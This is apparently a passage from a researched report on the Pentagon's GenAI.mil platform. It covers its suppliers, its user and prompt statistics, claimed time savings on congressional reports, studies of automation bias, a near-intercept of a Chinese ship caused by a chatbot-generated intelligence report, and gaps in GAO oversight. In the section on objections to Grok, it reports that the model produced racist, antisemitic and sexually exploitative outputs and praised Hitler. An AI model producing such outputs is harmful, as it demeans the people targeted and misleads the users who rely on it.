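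The contracts would settle the matter, but only parts of them are public. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents cover the four companies' 2025 agreements and later amendments, and many are heavily redacted. They include a contract for OpenAI's classified work, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

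These differences probably matter little to people who use GenAI.mil. Axios reported that the "all lawful use" requirement is hardly relevant to unclassified work. Users are unlikely to control autonomous weapons through an office chatbot. Surveillance is less clear-cut, because a lot of commercial data about Americans is unclassified. Still, the talks about GenAI.mil broke down mainly over uses of AI on other systems.

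### Objections to Grok

In February 2026 a coalition of more than 30 civic and public interest groups, in its third letter on the subject, urged the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies buy and use AI, to remove Grok from federal agencies. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes the groups' complaint of "persistent and escalating failures related to accuracy, neutrality, and safety", including racist, antisemitic and sexually exploitative outputs. The groups argued that these failures broke the administration's own requirements that the AI it buys be "truth-seeking, accurate, and ideologically neutral". SOAA, which quotes those requirements, also notes that Grok had praised Hitler.

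Neither the Pentagon nor the company appears to have replied publicly to the letter. When Grok launched, the Pentagon called it "top-tier" and pointed to its IL5 accreditation, which doesn't address any of the groups' complaints. The Pentagon could fairly say that the groups wrote six months before the launch and that the government version may behave differently from the public one, but it has not published any test that would show a difference. For a logistician comparing suppliers, the complaint about accuracy is probably the most relevant, and the easiest for the Pentagon to check.

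Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, called Grok "Hitler-friendly" in an October letter to Trump. They were asking about his reported use of the chatbot, not about GenAI.mil.

### Do three suppliers prevent dependence on one?

The Pentagon said in its Grok announcement that the addition was "eliminating vendor lock", which is when a customer can't leave a supplier without great cost or trouble.

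A sergeant can paste the same question and the same travel regulation into all three products and get what Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, calls "a first, second and third opinion". Three matching answers don't prove that the answer is correct, since all three models could be working from the same outdated copy. If Gemini goes down, the sergeant can carry on with ChatGPT. Before August, GenAI.mil had no such fallback, and a dispute with Google like the one with Anthropic could have left it with no model.

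Saved work is harder to move. If the sergeant has built the travel assistant in Google's Agent Designer and the unit now prefers ChatGPT, the sergeant can copy the instructions into a custom GPT and upload the regulation again. The answers then need checking again, because two models can follow the same instructions differently. Everyone in the unit also needs access to the new version. Old chats stay in the old product unless somebody copies them out. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies have announced a tool for moving agents, custom GPTs or Grok playbooks between products.

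That might take an afternoon for one assistant, but users had already built 100,000 agents by late April, according to SOAA, all of them on Google's product. A unit that has connected its own software to Gemini would probably have to rewrite some of that software too.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how hard it is to switch suppliers on a larger scale, though it mostly concerns classified systems rather than GenAI.mil. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the classified AI workload had moved by 10 September, after that deadline. The next day, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon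 follow. Lin had blocked part of the ban in the meantime, which may have slowed the move. Still, the Pentagon took more than six months to leave one company, even with other suppliers ready and an order from the president.

The Pentagon could make it easier to leave a supplier on GenAI.mil by requiring all of them to let users export their agents' instructions and files in a common format.

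## How it is used and who checks the results

More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in one week in September 2026 (Graham, 2026). About three million people have access, so roughly two thirds used it that week. Earlier counts are harder to interpret because they don't show how recently or how often anyone used the platform.

### What the user counts measure

Michael's figure of 80,000 for December 2025, the usual starting point, was the number of personnel using commercial AI tools, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. It isn't a count of GenAI.mil users. The site had a claimed 1.1 million unique users in February 2026, counting each person once however often they visited, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported a total of 1.2 million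 in late April. The total reached 1.5 million in June and almost 1.7 million by 2 July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

The counts from February to July appear to be running totals of everyone who had ever used the site. CDAO (2026) made this explicit in June, writing that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" it. A running total can't fall, and it includes people who tried the site once in December and never came back. If more than 2 million people used the site in one September week, the running total must also have passed 2 million, at least 300,000 more than in early July. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August may explain part of the rise.

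Some accounts mix these measures up. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* calls June's 1.5 million "daily users", but Rogelberg's account of the same remarks doesn't mention daily use. In February OpenAI described the platform as "used by 3 million" people, but that was the number who had access. The 1,775% in Rogelberg's headline is the increase from 80,000 to 1.5 million, which count different things. The 1.5 million users are 43% of the workforce if it numbers 3.5 million, as Rogelberg reports, or half if it numbers three million, the more common figure.

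Prompt counts give a better idea of how much people use the platform. By May, 1.3 million users had entered more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is an average of about 44 each, or fewer than two a week for someone who had joined at launch. Some people surely used it all day, so many others must have barely used it.

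Agent use probably follows a similar pattern. Users had built about 100,000 agents by late April, and CDO Magazine reported 870,000 agent sessions by May, so the average agent had run about nine times. The CDAO wrote in June that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Days later its head, Cameron Stanley, said there were more than 100,000 custom agents, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Perhaps the larger figure includes agents that users had since deleted or hadn't customized.

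### Use under orders

The figure of 2 million weekly users is limited evidence that employees found GenAI.mil useful, because Hegseth had ordered them to use it, the Air Force had closed its alternative, and every military branch except the Coast Guard had made it the main platform. In June the CDAO also moved GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching the department's policies, onto GenAI.mil, so someone who only wants to look up a regulation may now count as a user of generative AI.

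Usage figures don't distinguish a captain who opens the site once a week to satisfy a colonel from a clerk who uses it to finish paperwork in half the time. Repeated use is still better evidence that the platform is useful than a running total, because people tend to drop tools that waste their time, even when told to keep using them.

The CDAO wrote that users were "cutting many tasks from months to days", but didn't name the tasks or explain how it measured the time. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy directed the department to use metrics that assess what new AI tools do for its missions, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A useful test of GenAI.mil would time similar tasks with and without the platform and count the errors in both sets of results, but the Pentagon does not appear to have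 published one.

### A report to Congress in five hours

Michael's best-known example of a benefit is an annual report the Pentagon must send to Congress. At a Hudson Institute event in June, he said he could "load all the papers onto it" and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He seems to have meant this as an illustration, since Rogelberg's account doesn't identify a particular report or include a record of the hours.

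Taken at face value, the saving is 195 hours, or 97.5%. But Michael described a draft, and somebody still has to check it against the papers. If the five hours don't include checking, the saving shrinks like this:

| Hours spent checking | Total hours | Hours saved | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 195 | 97.5% |
| 20 | 25 | 175 | 87.5% |
| 50 | 55 | 145 | 72.5% |
| 100 | 105 | 95 | 47.5% |
| 195 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

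Fifty hours would be enough to spend ten minutes on each of 300 facts. If the 200 hours included collecting the papers and getting other offices to approve the text, and the five hours don't, that work also reduces the saving. But checking and this other work would together have to take almost five working weeks to cancel the saving. A large saving is therefore quite plausible even with careful checking, but it matters whether anyone does the checking.

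The total effect on the department would be modest. It had to send Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO data that Rogelberg cites. If each report took 200 hours and the platform saved 195 of those hours, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time employees. If staff then spent 50 hours checking each report, the savings would fall to the work of just under 100 employees, in a workforce of three million.

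There is a reasonable case for using AI this way, since many of these reports mostly compile material the department already has, and some of the people who used to write them have left. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said at a conference in April that the department had "lost some really, really good people" through its resignation program. He had asked a short-staffed team to produce a congressional report with GenAI.mil, and about a week later the team told him it was the best one they had written in five years. That is encouraging, but the team was judging its own work, and Glassman didn't identify the report, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier ones. Staff cuts also make checking harder, since the people who left may have been the ones who would have noticed a wrong figure.

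Congress may receive AI-generated text that nobody has properly verified. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) says it is unclear what process the Pentagon has for reviewing these reports. The article cites the consulting firm KPMG, which withdrew a report on business use of AI after the research group GPTZero found false claims and AI-generated errors in its case studies. KPMG's clients could look up the companies in those case studies, but a congressional committee often has no similar way to check the cost of a missile program, because the Pentagon's report may be its main source. If the model copied last year's figure, the committee could approve the wrong amount of money.

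Human authors also make mistakes, and they have reasons to make their own programs look good. Congress could ask that each AI-assisted report list the person who checked it and cite a source document for every figure. This would use up some of the 195 hours saved, but probably not many.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Telling people to check AI output doesn't ensure that they will catch its errors. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked on a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to get it wrong. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, and finding the right one required reading the interview notes carefully. About 84% of the consultants without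 AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short training on how to use it.

The trained group's result is awkward for the Pentagon, where the usual complaint is that too few people have had training. Perhaps the training made the consultants more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its mistakes. A course made up mainly of prompt-writing tips could do the same to soldiers. But the experiment also supports the Pentagon's enthusiasm, because consultants who used GPT-4 on tasks that suited it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but a user who has seen fifty good answers in a row may not check the next one closely.

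Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so soldiers might behave differently. Still, many GenAI.mil users had hardly used such tools before December 2025 and probably now know a little about AI, which was the level most prone to over-reliance in the study.

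### The Chinese ship

The most serious known case of this kind in the US military became public on 18 September 2026 in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

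The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as an intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Officials called off the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence and learned how the analyst had produced the report.

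One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, responded to CNN. The account therefore depends on the four sources, although they apparently agreed on the main events.

There is no good reason to blame GenAI.mil for this. Menon (2026) reports in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* that CNN didn't identify the chatbot and that it was unclear whether it was a commercial product or one built for the government. The use of classified signals intelligence also makes GenAI.mil a less likely source, since the analyst would have had to break the platform's ban on classified material.

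GenAI.mil users do, however, take the same two steps that caused the trouble. They ask a model to draw a conclusion from several documents, then to put it into an official format. Someone who receives a neat contract summary or award package can't tell from the text which sentences the model inferred. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

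### Who checks

The user is the first to check what GenAI.mil produces. The sergeant can compare the travel guide with the regulation in a few minutes. A commander who signs the guide takes responsibility for it but may see only the finished text. Unless the sergeant mentions that a model wrote it, the commander has no particular reason to look for the mistakes that models tend to make. This hardly matters for a travel guide, since someone will eventually complain about a rejected claim, but an error in a risk assessment or a report to Congress may go unnoticed for much longer.

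Saved prompts would help investigators trace such an error. The Federal Records Act defines a record by what it documents rather than by its format, so a chat can qualify if it shows how an office reached a decision. Offices don't have to keep every chat forever, because the National Archives' General Records Schedule 5.2 lets agencies destroy many intermediary records, such as minor working files, once they have the final version and no longer need the rest. An office preparing a report to Congress would be wise to keep the prompts, the uploaded papers and the model's first draft, so that an auditor who found a false figure could tell whether it came from the model or from a bad source.

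Above the commander, the CDAO is responsible. It launched GenAI.mil and also oversees "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Its Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to speed up adoption. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for the division, including an AI ethicist. As of February 2026 the CDAO had filled three of them, and officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the rest while it restructured, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

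GAO published these findings on 14 October 2026. It also found that the department's Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the military are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. The council has met again since, but it still has no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

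GAO also asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified any operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An Air Force response complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency, which could also be a problem with the models on GenAI.mil. GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, and the survey ended in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened.

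GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email, but they remained open in late October. The CDAO's other staff, the services or the suppliers may be testing GenAI.mil. The division would be an obvious place to compare the three products' error rates on military paperwork, but its three staff would struggle to do that because they also have to consider the rest of the department's AI.

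None of the main public audits of Pentagon AI has examined GenAI.mil, and press coverage of the platform mentions no such audit. GAO's other recent audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), analyzed contracts that agencies had awarded by February 2025, before the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the four AI companies. It found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract. The DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) reviewed the CDAO's governance of AI more than a year before the launch. Outsiders can't easily check the platform themselves, because the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, doesn't have to publish a list of its AI uses.

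Nobody has publicly audited GenAI.mil, though some of the reports that Congress uses to oversee the Pentagon may come from it. Congress could ask GAO or the inspector general for an audit. It could also insist that the Pentagon act on recommendations it has already received, as GAO suggested in October. One was for the CDAO to set a timeline for defining who belongs to its AI workforce. According to GAO, the Pentagon partly agreed and promised some of the work by September 2026, but said it needed more money. GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May.
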